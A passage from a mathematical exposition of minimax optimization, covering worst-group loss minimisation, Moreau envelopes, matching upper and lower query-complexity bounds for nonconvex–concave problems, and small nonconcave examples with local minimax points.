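The reply is convincing for functions that are already concave in y, because any positive μ makes them strongly concave and a small one changes the problem only slightly. It is much weaker for other functions, because the penalty must outweigh the loss's upward curvature to produce strong concavity. In the first example, a penalty of 0.01 would leave the second derivative as high as 4.99, and strong concavity requires a penalty above 5. A penalty that large excludes the strong attacks that the training was perhaps meant to withstand.

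## Nonconvex–concave problems: minimising the worst group's loss

A model can have a low average loss and still perform badly on a small group. Suppose nine tenths of the recordings used to train a speech recogniser come from speakers with one accent. A model with an error rate of 10 per cent on those recordings and 60 per cent on the rest has an average error rate of 15 per cent. A model with an error rate of 20 per cent on both groups has a higher average, but its highest error rate for any group is 20 per cent instead of 60.

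To favour the fairer model, an engineer can minimise the largest of the group losses ℓ₁(x), …, ℓₙ(x), where x holds the model's parameters. As a minimax problem this is

f(x, y) = y₁ℓ₁(x) + … + yₙℓₙ(x),

where the maximising player chooses group weights y that are nonnegative and sum to 1. Capping each weight at 1/k gives a milder version, in which the maximum over y is the average of the k largest losses.

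The function f is linear in y and so has no curvature in that variable. If a single group has the highest loss, the best response puts all the weight on it. If two groups tie for the highest loss, every split of the weight between them is a best response.

### Kinks in the value function

With two groups, write the weights as (1 + y)/2 and (1 − y)/2, with y between −1 and 1. Then

f = ½(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) + ½y(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

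Near a tie the trouble comes from the last term. Leave out the average and write x for half the difference between the losses, and what remains is xy with |y| ≤ 1. Its value function is

Φ(x) = max over |y| ≤ 1 of xy = |x|.

The best response is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. As in the cake problem, it jumps at the tie, here x = 0, and the slope of Φ also jumps there from −1 to 1.

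Training tends to run into such kinks, because lowering the worst group's loss often brings it level with another group's. Gradient descent on Φ then stops working properly. With a step size of 0.1, it alternates between x = 0.03 and x = −0.07 forever. The gradient's length can't be used to decide when to stop either, since it is 1 at every x except zero. Lin and colleagues point out that the same example violates an assumption in an earlier analysis of a single-loop method, because Φ is bounded below but f is not.

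### Rounding the kink

Subtracting (μ/2)y² gives the maximising player some curvature. The slope in y becomes x − μy, so the best response is x/μ if that lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise the nearer endpoint. Substituting it gives

Φ_μ(x) = x²/(2μ) for |x| ≤ μ, and |x| − μ/2 for |x| > μ.

A parabola has replaced the tip of the V. It meets the straight parts at |x| = μ with the same height and slope, and the new curve is never more than μ/2 below the old one. With μ = 0.01, the slope rises from −1 to 1 over an interval of width 0.02, so the second derivative there is 1/μ = 100.

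For the two groups, the penalty makes the maximising player split the weight between them when their losses are close. If half the difference between the losses is 0.004 and μ = 0.01, then y = 0.4 and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

Methods for strongly concave problems work on the penalised function. How small μ has to be depends on what counts as a solution.

### The Moreau envelope

Φ can have kinks, but only of one kind. Since f is smooth with constant L, f(x, y) + (L/2)|x|² is convex in x for every y. A maximum of convex functions is convex. Therefore

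Φ(x) + (L/2)|x|² is convex,

which is the definition of weak convexity with constant L. The kinks of a weakly convex function point downwards, as in |x|. The function −|x| is not weakly convex, because no parabola added to it can remove the upward point.

The Moreau envelope of Φ is

Φ_env(c) = min over x of [Φ(x) + L|x − c|²].

The quadratic term in the bracket is twice what is needed to make Φ convex, so the bracketed function is strongly convex in x with constant L and has a single minimiser, p(c). The envelope is smooth even where Φ is not, with gradient 2L(c − p(c)).

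For Φ(x) = |x| and L = 1, the envelope is c² when |c| ≤ ½ and |c| − ¼ beyond, which is the earlier rounded curve with μ = ½. In this example, adding curvature in y and taking an envelope in x produce the same family of curves. The added curvature is part of the algorithm, and μ can be tiny, whereas the envelope is used to measure the result and has a fixed L. A method can meet the target without computing the envelope.

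If the envelope's gradient at c has length at most ε, then p(c) is at most ε/(2L) away from c. That gradient, 2L(c − p(c)), is also a subgradient of Φ at p(c), so c is close to a point where Φ has a subgradient of length at most ε. In one dimension, the subgradients at a kink are all the slopes from the left one to the right one, so at the bottom of |x| they run from −1 to 1 and include zero. For Φ(x) = |x| with L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the envelope's gradient implies |c| ≤ 0.005.

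The target also makes sense for groups. A subgradient of the largest loss is a weighted average of the gradients of the groups tied for worst. If some such average is zero, no direction lowers all of those groups' losses to first order, since it would have to lower the weighted average too. The worst loss may still be high, and other groups' losses may be much lower, but a local method for nonconvex problems can't guarantee much more.

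### Game stationarity is a weaker target

Game stationarity within ε limits each player's slope, but it permits the group weights to be on the wrong group.

Let the losses of two groups be

ℓ₁(x) = 1 and ℓ₂(x) = 1.0002 + 0.02x,

and let y, between 0 and 1, now be the weight on the second group. At x = 0 and y = 0, the slope in x is zero because all the weight is on a group whose loss is flat. The slope in y is ℓ₂ − ℓ₁ = 0.0002. The pair is therefore game-stationary within 0.0002. Yet the second group is worse off, and its loss could be reduced by moving x to the left, along a slope of 0.02. With L = 1, the minimiser in the envelope is p(0) = −0.01, where the groups tie, so the envelope's gradient is also 0.02. That is 100 times the tolerance of the game-stationary pair.

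In general, let D be the diameter of Y. If the slope in y is at most ε, concavity implies that the maximising player gains at most εD by switching to a best response. Combined with weak convexity, this limits the envelope gradient to order √(LDε) when ε is small, and the example shows that it can be that large. Getting an envelope gradient of δ from a game-stationary pair may therefore require a tolerance as small as δ²/(LD).

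The reverse conversion loses no accuracy. If the envelope gradient at c has length at most ε, solving the game f(x, y) + L|x − c|², which is strongly convex in x and concave in y, gives a saddle point that is game-stationary within ε. At that point, y is an exact best response and the gradient of f in x is 2L(c − x), which has length at most ε.

### Two rates from one argument

With strong concavity, the best methods take order √κ·LΔ/ε² gradient queries to reach either target, where Δ is the initial gap between Φ and its lowest value. To apply this here, we subtract (μ/2)|y|² from the objective, using the largest μ that still lets us reach the target, and set κ = L/μ. We assume that Y contains zero, so |y| ≤ D.

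For game stationarity, the penalty changes the slope in y by μ|y|, which is at most μD. Choosing μ = ε/(4D) keeps this below ε/4 and leaves the rest of the tolerance for the solver. Then κ = 4LD/ε, and the cost is of order

√(LD/ε)·LΔ/ε² = L^(3/2)·D^(1/2)·Δ/ε^(5/2).

For the value function, the penalty lowers Φ by at most μD²/2, but the relevant quantity is how far it moves the minimiser in the envelope. Let p be the minimiser with the original Φ and p′ the minimiser with the penalised one. Both brackets are strongly convex with constant L. Comparing each bracket at the two points and adding the inequalities gives

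L|p − p′|² ≤ μD²/2.

The envelope's gradient therefore changes by 2L|p − p′| ≤ D√(2Lμ). This is at most ε/2 if μ = ε²/(8LD²), which makes κ = 8L²D²/ε² and the cost of order

(LD/ε)·LΔ/ε² = L²DΔ/ε³.

The square root is why working with the value function takes more computation. In the two-group example, a penalty with μ = 0.0004 lowers the envelope gradient at x = 0 from 0.02 to about 0.007. That change is more than 30 times μ and nearly half of what the bound allows, which shows that the square root isn't an artefact of a loose inequality.

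With L = D = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, stationarity of the value function requires κ = 80,000, while game stationarity requires only κ = 400. Ignoring constants, they take 1,000,000 and 100,000 queries respectively. If the worst group's loss is what matters, however, aiming for game stationarity can take more queries, because reaching an envelope gradient of δ this way can require ε of order δ²/(LD), and so order 1/δ⁵ queries instead of 1/δ³.

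The same substitution accounts for the rates of slower methods, including those that Zhang and colleagues list in their comparison of single-loop algorithms:

| Method with curvature added | Cost with strong concavity | Value function | Game stationarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent ascent | κ²/ε² | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁴ |
| Smoothed gradient descent ascent | κ/ε² | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε³ |
| Accelerated methods | √κ/ε² | 1/ε³ | 1/ε^(5/2) |

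Gradient descent ascent also works without the added curvature. Lin, Jin and Jordan proved in 2019 that it reaches a point with a small envelope gradient in order 1/ε⁶ queries, provided that x moves much more slowly than y and f is not too steep in x. The best response may jump, so they could not show that y stays close to one. They instead treated the maximising player as solving a slowly changing concave problem, and compared values of f. With noisy gradients, their bound is of order 1/ε⁸ queries.

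Methods with nested loops were already faster. *Efficient Algorithms for Smooth Minimax Optimization* reached 1/ε³ for the value function in 2019, and *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Minimax Optimization* reached both 1/ε³ and 1/ε^(5/2) in 2020, in each case with an extra factor of log²(1/ε). In January 2025, Lin and colleagues still wrote that no lower bound was known for the class, so nobody knew whether these rates could be improved.

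### Chains that gradients reveal one link at a time

Several teams proved the lower bounds in the autumn of 2026. In *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, Pan, Zheng and Li (2026) proved that, for small enough ε, every deterministic first-order method needs in the worst case order L²DΔ/ε³ queries for the value function and order L^(3/2)·D^(1/2)·Δ/ε^(5/2) for game stationarity. The two targets therefore differ in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues proved the same two bounds for zero-respecting methods.

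As in the lower bounds for strongly concave problems, the coordinates of the hard functions form a chain, and a zero-respecting method uncovers at most one new link per query. The construction differs in how it fits the chain inside a bounded set Y.

For the value function, Wu, Gu and Yang (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, run the chain through a series of stages. Each stage enters a block of N coordinates of y through an x-coordinate a and leaves it through another, b. Apart from a scale factor and a term in b alone, the block contributes

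−½(y₁ − y₂)² − … − ½(y_{N−1} − y_N)² − y₁²/(2N) + (a·y₁ − ½b·y_N)/√N.

Suppose a has just become nonzero while b and the whole block are still zero. Within the block, only the slope in y₁ is then nonzero, and it equals a/√N. Once y₁ has moved, the slope in y₂ equals y₁, so the next query allows y₂ to move, and so on down the block. The slope in b stays zero until y_N has moved.

The maximum over the block, including the term in b, is ½(a − b/2)² for every N. The value function therefore doesn't contain the block's variables, and it couples a directly to b. The block hinders only methods that have to find the best response by following gradients.

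The limits on Δ and D determine how long the chain can be. The x-coordinates have to be of size about ε/L for the slopes to be of order ε. Each stage then lowers Φ by about ε²/L, which leaves room for about LΔ/ε² stages. The best response in a block has N entries of size up to about √N·ε/L, so its length is about Nε/L. It must fit inside Y, which limits N to about LD/ε. Multiplying the two gives

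(LΔ/ε²)·(LD/ε) = L²DΔ/ε³.

With L = D = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 10,000 stages with 100 links each, leaving out constants.

The proof must still show that the envelope gradient stays above ε until the end. The function is lower when each stage's main x-coordinate has risen from about zero to a fixed higher level. While the last of these coordinates is still zero, either the first has not risen, some coordinate is stuck between the two levels, or a stage that has risen is next to one that has not. In each case, the terms of f produce a slope above ε.

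Letting μ go to zero in the older lower bound for strongly concave problems does not give this result. As Wu and colleagues explain, the best responses in that construction then grow until they no longer fit inside Y. Truncating them changes the value function and invalidates the proof, while shrinking the whole construction weakens the bound. In the hardest known examples, those of Pan and colleagues, f has a small curvature in y, of order L/N². Since N is about LD/ε, this curvature is of order ε²/(LD²), the same as the penalty the method adds in the upper bound.

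Game stationarity also involves y, so it needs a different construction. The proof has to rule out every permitted y, including points on the boundary of Y, where the constraint can cancel a large slope. Pan and colleagues use blocks in which coordinates of x and y alternate. Each block has only about √(LD/ε) pairs of coordinates, or 10 in the numerical example, and the power of 1/ε is lower because the blocks are shorter.

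A method that is not zero-respecting could try coordinates at random or start in a well-chosen direction. The earlier answers determine a deterministic method's next query, so Pan and colleagues can add unused variables and rotate the axes to suit that method, ensuring that its queries still uncover the chain one link at a time. *Matching Randomized Bounds for Finite-Sum Nonconvex-Concave Optimization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the 1/ε³ bound to randomised methods. An AI research system at Peking University again did nearly all of the work.

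Their theorem also covers averages over n examples, where each query uses one example. At high accuracy, the optimal number of queries is of order n^(3/4)·L²DΔ/ε³, up to a logarithmic factor. With n = 10,000, this is a tenth of the number needed if every gradient used all the examples. Some of their hard functions may have exponentially many variables, so problems with fewer variables could be easier.

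### Methods that meet the bounds

The logarithms in the older upper bounds come from the inner loop. As in the strongly concave case, a nested method solves a series of games with L|x − c|² added to the objective, moving the centre c to each new solution. If it solves each game to an accuracy that depends on ε, each round needs more iterations by a factor of log(1/ε).

Tracked-FOAM, the method of Pan and colleagues, keeps the solver's full state when the centre moves. If E bounds the solver's error and the centre moves by d, the error in the new game is at most 2E + 24L|d|². The inner loop then only has to reduce this bound by a factor of 400, which takes order √κ queries regardless of ε. Longer moves of the centre leave a larger error but also lower the envelope by more, and the proof balances these two effects. The resulting number of queries matches the lower bounds for both targets up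 to a constant, with no extra logarithmic factor.

*Efficient Parameter-Free First-Order Methods for Nonsmooth Composite Minimax Optimization* (Ke, Mei and Zhang, 2026) also removes the logarithm from the 1/ε^(5/2) rate. One version of its method works without knowing L, D or any other problem constant in advance. This matters for neural networks, where L is rarely known.

Zhang and colleagues did away with the inner loop. Each iteration takes one extragradient step on the penalised game, with momentum for y only, and then moves the centre slightly towards the new x:

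c_new = c + β(x_new − c).

The method moves the centre before solving the game, so the solution keeps changing. The proof adds the value of the penalised envelope to a measure of how far the current pair is from that solution, and shows that the sum decreases while the envelope's gradient is large. Each iteration needs only two new gradients. The leading terms match the lower bounds for both the value function and game stationarity. However, the guarantee for the value function is an average over a randomly chosen iterate, while for game stationarity the method can identify a good pair from gradients it has already computed.

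A method with an optimal order can still need a very large number of iterations. With L = D = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, 1/ε³ is only a million, but their theorem sets β to about 0.0000003 for the value function and requires about 1.2 trillion iterations. For game stationarity it requires about 70 billion. The step sizes in such theorems are chosen so that the proof works for every function in the class, and nobody would train a model with them.

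### Noisy gradients

When each query returns a random estimate with variance σ², the best query count under strong concavity is of order κ/ε⁴. Inserting the two values of κ gives 1/ε⁶ for the value function and 1/ε⁵ for game stationarity. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved both rates for a single-loop method in *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex–(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization*. SAPD+, an earlier method with nested loops, had already reached 1/ε⁶.

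Wu, Gu and Yang proved a matching lower bound of order L³D²Δσ²/ε⁶ for the value function, using the same chain. As under strong concavity, noise hides most links in y, and each query reveals the next one with only a small probability p. Slopes along a block are at most of order ε/√N, so p can be as small as about ε²/(Nσ²) without exceeding the allowed variance. With σ = 1, N = 100 and ε = 0.01, a method needs about a million queries to reveal each of a million links.

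Variance reduction is the standard way to handle noise in nonconvex minimisation. It evaluates the gradient at two nearby points using the same random sample, so that most of the noise cancels in the difference. This requires the sampled gradients to be smooth on average. Under strong concavity, it changes the complexity from κ/ε⁴ to κ^(3/2)/ε³. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2026) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* that this dependence on κ and ε is the best possible.

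Variance reduction thus removes a factor of 1/ε from the rate and adds a factor of √κ. For game stationarity, √κ is of order 1/√ε, so the rate improves from 1/ε⁵ to 1/ε^(9/2). For the value function, √κ is of order 1/ε, so the two factors cancel and the rate does not improve. Song and Xu (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Stochastic First-Order Algorithms with Variance Reduction*, confirmed that zero-respecting methods cannot avoid this by using shared samples more cleverly. The paper's lower bound is still of order 1/ε⁶ when a method may query any finite batch of points with the same sample.

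In all these counts, a single query returns the gradients in both x and y. Wu, Gu and Yang ask whether the two should be counted separately, since nearly all the links in their chain are coordinates of y. This structure suggests that order 1/ε² gradients in x might be enough, with or without noise, alongside the 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁶ gradients in y. No known method achieves this. Such a method would be useful for worst-group training, where the gradient in y is just the list of group losses and takes less computation than the gradient in x.

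## A maximising player whose problem is not concave: three small functions

When the objective is not concave in y, the maximising player's local search can end at a local maximum that is not global, and a saddle point may not exist. Jin and colleagues give three functions of two scalar variables that show these difficulties one at a time.

### The order of play: sin(x + y)

Let f(x, y) = sin(x + y). For any x, the maximising player can choose y = π/2 − x and get 1, so Φ(x) = 1. If the maximising player chooses first, the minimising player can choose x = −π/2 − y and make the payoff −1. The min-max is therefore 1 and the max-min is −1.

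The function f fails Sion's condition on its shape. For some x, sin(x + y) is high on two separate intervals of y and low between them, so it is not even quasiconcave in y. Unbounded choices are not the cause, because both values stay the same if each player is limited to the interval from 0 to 2π.

There is no saddle point even if each player compares only nearby choices. The slopes in x and y both equal cos(x + y), which is zero only where sin(x + y) is 1 or −1. The minimising player gains by moving in either direction where sin(x + y) is 1, and the maximising player does where it is −1.

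Gradient descent ascent with equal step sizes lowers x by as much as it raises y, so x + y never changes. From (0, 0) with step size 0.1, x falls by 0.1 and y rises by 0.1 at every step, while f stays at 0. With step sizes α for x and β for y, the sum changes by (β − α)·cos(x + y) per step. If the steps are small, the sine settles at 1 when β is larger and at −1 when α is larger, which in each case is the value that the player with the larger step size would get by moving second.

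If both players can randomise, the two orders of play again give the same value. When the minimising player chooses x = 0 or x = π with equal probability, the average of sin(y) and sin(y + π) is zero for every y. The maximising player can guarantee zero in the same way. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that randomising works for every continuous f on compact sets. It works because the average payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. However, the randomised problem has infinitely many variables, one for each possible choice.

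Jin and colleagues show that the minimising player can come within ε of the randomised value by picking with equal probability from N fixed choices. N is of order d²(SD/ε)²·log(SD/ε), where d is the number of variables, D is the diameter of each player's set and S bounds the steepness of f. With d = 10, SD = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 23,000 copies of x, ignoring constant factors, and the enlarged problem is still not concave in y. Randomising also helps only against an opponent who cannot see the outcome of the draw, so it does not help against an attacker who can inspect a trained classifier and see which weights the engineer drew.

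### A solution that is not a saddle point: −x² + 5xy − y²

This function is strongly concave in y, so the maximising player has an easy problem. The best response is y = 5x/2, and substituting it gives

Φ(x) = −x² + 25x²/2 − 25x²/4 = 21x²/4.

The minimising player should therefore choose x = 0, and the maximising player then chooses y = 0. The origin is not a saddle point, because with y fixed at 0, f is −x², which falls as x moves away from 0. The minimising player stays at x = 0 only because the maximising player would react to a move. If the maximising player chooses first, there is no solution, since for any fixed y the minimising player can make f as low as desired.

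Whether gradient descent ascent finds the origin depends on how fast the reaction is. Let the steps shrink until both players move continuously, with y moving γ times as fast as x:

dx/dt = 2x − 5y, dy/dt = γ(5x − 2y).

The coefficients form a two-by-two matrix whose diagonal entries sum to 2 − 2γ and whose determinant is −4γ + 25γ = 21γ. Solutions converge to zero exactly when the diagonal sum is negative and the determinant is positive. The determinant is positive for every γ > 0, so the origin is stable exactly when γ > 1.

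The diagonal entries are the two players' own curvatures. The minimising player's curvature pushes x away from zero at rate 2, and the maximising player's pulls y back at rate 2γ. The coupling rotates the pair around the origin, so both effects act on it alternately. At γ = 1 the two effects balance, and the pair travels forever around an ellipse on which 5x² − 4xy + 5y² is constant. At γ = 2 each turn multiplies the pair's distance from the origin by about 0.37, while at γ = ½ each turn multiplies it by about 2.7.

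### A solution that is not stationary: 0.2xy − cos y

Let x lie between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. The term −cos y has two peaks of equal height, at y = −π and y = π. The term 0.2xy tilts the landscape, raising the right-hand peak when x is positive and the left-hand one when x is negative. The value function follows whichever peak is higher, which makes it

Φ(x) = 0.2|x|·(π + arcsin(0.2|x|)) + √(1 − 0.04x²),

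or roughly 1 + 0.63|x|. Its lowest point is x = 0, where y = π and y = −π are both best responses.

At (0, π), however, the slope of f in x is 0.2π, or about 0.63, so a minimising player who follows the slope downhill moves left. The value function rises in that direction because the best response switches to the other peak, but a maximising player who climbs by small steps stays near π and does not reach that peak. At x = −0.5 the two peaks compare as follows.

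| Peak at y = | Value of f | Slope of f in x |
|---|---|---|
| 3.04 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| −3.24 | 1.32 | −0.65 |

Danskin's theorem gives the slope of Φ as the slope of f at the higher peak, −0.65. Descent uses the slope at the lower peak, which has the opposite sign, so it moves x the wrong way until x reaches the edge at −1. There y = 2.94 and f = 0.39, and neither player can gain by a small move. If the maximising player chose the best y instead, f would be 1.65, the maximum of Φ. The point (−1, 2.94) does solve the max-min problem, in which the order of the players is reversed and the value is 0.39.

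A strongly concave problem has only one peak, and in a concave problem all peaks are equally high. Without concavity, computing Φ(x) means finding the highest of possibly many peaks. Local ascent gives only a lower bound on Φ(x), so any error makes the result look better for the minimising player than it is. At the wrong peak, the gradient in x describes how that peak's height changes and may give no information about Φ.

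The methods for smoother problems would still work if some procedure could always find a point nearly as high as the highest peak. Jin and colleagues analyse gradient descent in x when the y used at each step gives a value within δ of the maximum. This error adds at most 4Lδ to the bound on the average squared gradient of the Moreau envelope. With L = 1, keeping the added term to 0.01² requires δ to be no more than 0.000025, whereas the lower peak in the table is 0.63 below the maximum.

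When y is a single variable, an engineer can try a fine grid of values. With m variables, a grid of 100 values per variable has 100^m points, too many to evaluate when m is more than a handful. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) describes random sampling of Y as the standard alternative, but a sample can miss a narrow peak, as ascent can.

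### Local saddle points and local minimax points

In ordinary minimisation, people who cannot find a global minimum settle for a local one. There are two ways to settle for a local solution in a minimax problem.

A pair (x*, y*) is a local saddle point if, for some δ > 0,

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) whenever |x − x*| ≤ δ and |y − y*| ≤ δ.

Each player tests small moves while the other stays put. A local minimax point lets the maximising player react. It requires y* to be a local maximum of f(x*, y), and x* to be a local minimum of

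g_r(x) = max over |y − y*| ≤ r of f(x, y)

for every sufficiently small radius r > 0. The function g_r is the value function against an opponent who can move only a distance r from y*.

Suppose each player has one variable and both first derivatives of f are zero at the pair being tested. Let a and b be the second derivatives of f in x and in y at that pair, and c the mixed second derivative. Changing x by a small amount u and y by a small amount v changes f by about ½au² + cuv + ½bv². If b is negative, the maximising player's best response to u is v = −cu/b, and the change becomes ½(a − c²/b)u². The pair is therefore a local minimax point if b < 0 and a − c²/b > 0.

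| | Local saddle point | Local minimax point |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | b ≤ 0 and, if b < 0, a − c²/b ≥ 0 |
| Sufficient | a > 0 and b < 0 | b < 0 and a − c²/b > 0 |

For −x² + 5xy − y², a = b = −2 and c = 5, so a − c²/b = 10.5. The origin passes the test for a local minimax point but fails the test for a local saddle point. With several variables, a, b and c become matrices, a − cb⁻¹cᵀ replaces a − c²/b, and each inequality has to hold in every direction.

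Every local saddle point is also a local minimax point. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, characterise the difference exactly for continuous f. At a local saddle point, one neighbourhood of x* works for every small radius r within which the maximising player can move. At other local minimax points, the neighbourhood has to shrink with r. The origin is such a point for −x² + 5xy − y², because the minimising player does better by leaving it once |x| exceeds about 4.8r. If the maximising player can move only 0.01, for example, the minimising player gains by moving to x = 0.05.

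The right definition therefore depends on whether the maximising player can respond to the other player's move. Jin and colleagues favour local minimax points because the players in machine-learning problems usually move in order. For example, an engineer fixes a classifier, and an attacker studies it before choosing the alterations. In such a problem, the saddle-point test rejects good choices of x because they would be poor against an opponent whose choice stayed fixed. If neither player sees the other's move, as in matching pennies, this objection does not apply and the local saddle point is the natural target. It is also easier to reach, because continuous gradient descent ascent is stable there at every speed ratio γ if the second derivatives are strictly of the right sign.

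Local saddle points and local minimax points need not exist. The function sin(x + y) has no local saddle point, though every pair with x + y = π/2 is a local minimax point. The function y² − 2xy, with both variables between −1 and 1, has no local minimax point either. It curves upwards in y, so it can have a local maximum in y only at y = 1 or y = −1. Against y = 1 the payoff is 1 − 2x, so the minimising player raises x until it reaches 1, where y = 1 is the maximising player's worst choice. Similarly, against y = −1 the minimising player lowers x to −1, where y = −1 is the worst choice. The global solution, x = 0, therefore does not give a local minimax point.

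A local minimax point can also be a poor answer. In the example with two peaks, the pair (−1, 2.94) is a local saddle point, and so a local minimax point, although it has the worst possible x. Jin and colleagues prove that a global minimax point is also a local one if every local maximum in y is a global maximum and f curves downwards strongly enough around it. Because of the second peak, this condition fails at every x except zero, where the two peaks are equally high but lowering each one requires moving x in the opposite direction.

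### Whether gradient methods find local minimax points

For −x² + 5xy − y², raising γ above 1 was enough to make the origin stable. Jin and colleagues prove a general version for twice-differentiable functions. They show that as γ grows without limit, the points where continuous gradient descent ascent is stable become exactly the local minimax points that pass the sufficient test, except possibly where f has no curvature in some direction of y.

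At any fixed γ the match is imperfect. For example, let f(x, y) = x² + xy + y²/8. At the origin f curves upwards in y, so the maximising player is at a local minimum. The diagonal sum is now −2 + γ/4 and the determinant is γ/2, so the method still converges there for every γ below 8. Jin and colleagues construct an example of this kind for every ratio, so no single ratio prevents false solutions for all functions. If f is strongly concave in y, such false solutions cannot occur, and the necessary ratio depends on κ.

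The exceptions turned out to matter. Zhang, Poupart and Yu study

f(x, y) = −x² + xy,

which is linear in y, so b = 0. The origin is a local minimax point, because g_r(x) = r|x| − x² is at least zero for |x| ≤ r. Continuous gradient descent ascent follows dx/dt = 2x − y and dy/dt = γx. The diagonal sum is 2 whatever γ is, since the maximising player has no curvature to contribute, and the origin is unstable at every ratio. Zhang, Poupart and Yu prove that momentum and alternating steps don't help either.

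Extragradient can converge here, but only with unusual step sizes. The small pull towards the solution that the trial step produced on xy now has to outweigh the push from −x². For small α, one step multiplies the squared distance, measured in suitable coordinates, by about 1 + 2α − αβ, so β has to exceed 2. With α = 0.05, β must lie between about 2.9 and 15. This function's smoothness constant L is about 2.4, and theorems usually require step sizes below 1/L, or 0.41. Analyses that let both step sizes shrink to zero do not capture this convergence.

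Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) asked in *Open Problem* whether any method that uses only function values and gradients converges to local minimax points and to nothing else. They had shown that extragradient with two step sizes reaches some of the points without curvature in y, for a range of β ending at 1/L. That result does not cover the origin of −x² + xy, because β would have to be above 2.

They also question whether a method should find this origin. If y must stay between −1 and 1 but x may go further, then Φ(x) = |x| − x². This is −2 at x = 2, so the origin is locally but not globally optimal. If y is unrestricted, Φ is infinite everywhere except at x = 0, and the origin is the global solution. Zhang, Poupart and Yu prove that local minimax points of quadratic functions are always global in this case. The local definition does not distinguish between the two cases. Chae and colleagues suggest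 letting the maximising player react only in directions in which f is curved, which would disqualify the origin here but not the origin for xy.

Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023) propose another refinement in *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems*. They call a local minimax point calm if, for some fixed M, the maximising player can always answer a small move in x with a move at most M times as large. The origin of −x² + xy is calm, because y = x is a sufficient answer. The origin of −x² + xy³ is a local minimax point but is not calm. Answering x = 0.001 requires y = 0.1, which is a hundred times as large, and the ratio grows without limit as x approaches 0.

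Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*, answered part of the open question for calm points. Their method gives y some curvature by subtracting (s/2)(y − v)², where the anchor v slowly follows y. On −x² + xy with v held fixed, the value function becomes

−x² + vx + x²/(2s),

which is convex when s is below ½. This is the penalty used for concave problems, except that the moving anchor removes its effect at the solution, where y = v.

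The penalty alone cannot detect a false solution. Consider x²/2 + xy + p(y), where p(y) = 0.02(1 − cos 10y)² is close to 50y⁴ near zero. With x = 0, the function has a local minimum in y at y = 0, but the second derivative of p is zero there, so the necessary conditions for a local minimax point all hold. Hu and Simchi-Levi therefore add a direct comparison. At each step, the method picks a random point near the proposed y and moves there if f is higher by more than a margin. The margin shrinks with the gradient, so a lasting improvement eventually exceeds it.

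In 30 runs of 300,000 steps on this function, the new method reached the true local minimax points, near (0.28, −0.28) and (−0.28, 0.28). Two extragradient methods did not, and their plotted paths end at the origin, as do those of the new method without comparisons. All runs started within 0.00015 of the origin, so they show that the older methods fail to leave a false solution, but not how often those methods would reach one from further away. The margin also matters, because with a margin of zero on xy, the new method accepted about half of the random moves and never settled.

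The theorem guarantees convergence when the method starts near a calm local minimax point where the full matrix of second derivatives is invertible. If this matrix is invertible at every stationary point and at least one calm solution exists, the method converges with probability one to a calm solution from any starting point that is not stationary. To do this, it may restart at random points throughout the space, and the theorem puts no limit on the number of queries. In many dimensions, a random restart is very unlikely to land near a solution, so the result is compatible with proofs that the worst case is hard. The case of points that are not calm remains open.

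### Convex in x, nonconcave in y

The functions 0.2xy − cos y and y² − 2xy are linear in x, so they belong to the convex–nonconcave class. The value function is a maximum of convex functions and is therefore convex, so every local minimum is global, whatever the shape of f in y.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unified Single-loop Alternating Gradient Projection Algorithm* that maximising over y, even for a single x, is NP-hard in general. Their example is a robust support vector machine with f = v(w·u + b), where the minimising player chooses the weights w and offset b, and the maximising player chooses u and v. The function f is linear in w and b, but the product of v and u makes it nonconcave in the maximising player's variables.

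Convexity does make errors in the maximisation less harmful. Suppose f(x, ŷ) is within δ of Φ(x). Then for every x′

Φ(x′) ≥ f(x′, ŷ) ≥ f(x, ŷ) + ∂f/∂x(x, ŷ)·(x′ − x) ≥ Φ(x) − δ + ∂f/∂x(x, ŷ)·(x′ − x).

The slope at ŷ is therefore a valid slope for Φ up to an error of δ, and a subgradient method can get within about δ of the global minimum. With the two peaks, δ was 0.63 at x = −0.5, while Φ ranges only from 1 to 1.65, so the guarantee rules out almost none of Φ's values.

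Game-stationary points are much easier to find. Replacing f by −f and swapping the players turns the problem into a nonconvex–concave one without changing its game-stationary points. The optimal complexity that Pan and colleagues established for nonconvex–concave problems, of order 1/ε^(5/2), therefore applies here too, including the lower bound. In the formula, D becomes the diameter of X, and Δ becomes the amount by which min_x f(x, y) can still rise from its starting value. If f is strongly convex in x, the complexity falls to order √κ/ε², where κ is calculated from the curvature in x.

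In 2020, Xu and colleagues proved guarantees for a simpler method that alternates one projected step in x with one in y. It needs order 1/ε⁴ queries, or 1/ε² when f is strongly convex in x. They also warn that changing the order of the players can lead a method to quite different solutions, even if it leaves the stationary points of f unchanged.

The function 0.2xy − cos y shows that a game-stationary point may be worth little. It has five such points. Four have x = −1 or x = 1, where Φ is largest. The fifth is the origin, where x = 0 minimises Φ but y = 0 is the maximising player's worst reply. Methods for the swapped problem seek the highest value of min_x f(x, y), and therefore the max-min solution, whose payoff is 0.39, while the min-max value is 1.

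Another reformulation keeps the original order of play. Let x have d variables and let X be compact and convex. For any number c, the choices of x that hold f(x, y) to at most c form a convex set for each y. By Helly's theorem, all these sets have a point in common if every d + 1 of them do. The min-max therefore equals the largest value of

min over x of max(f(x, y₁), …, f(x, y_{d+1}))

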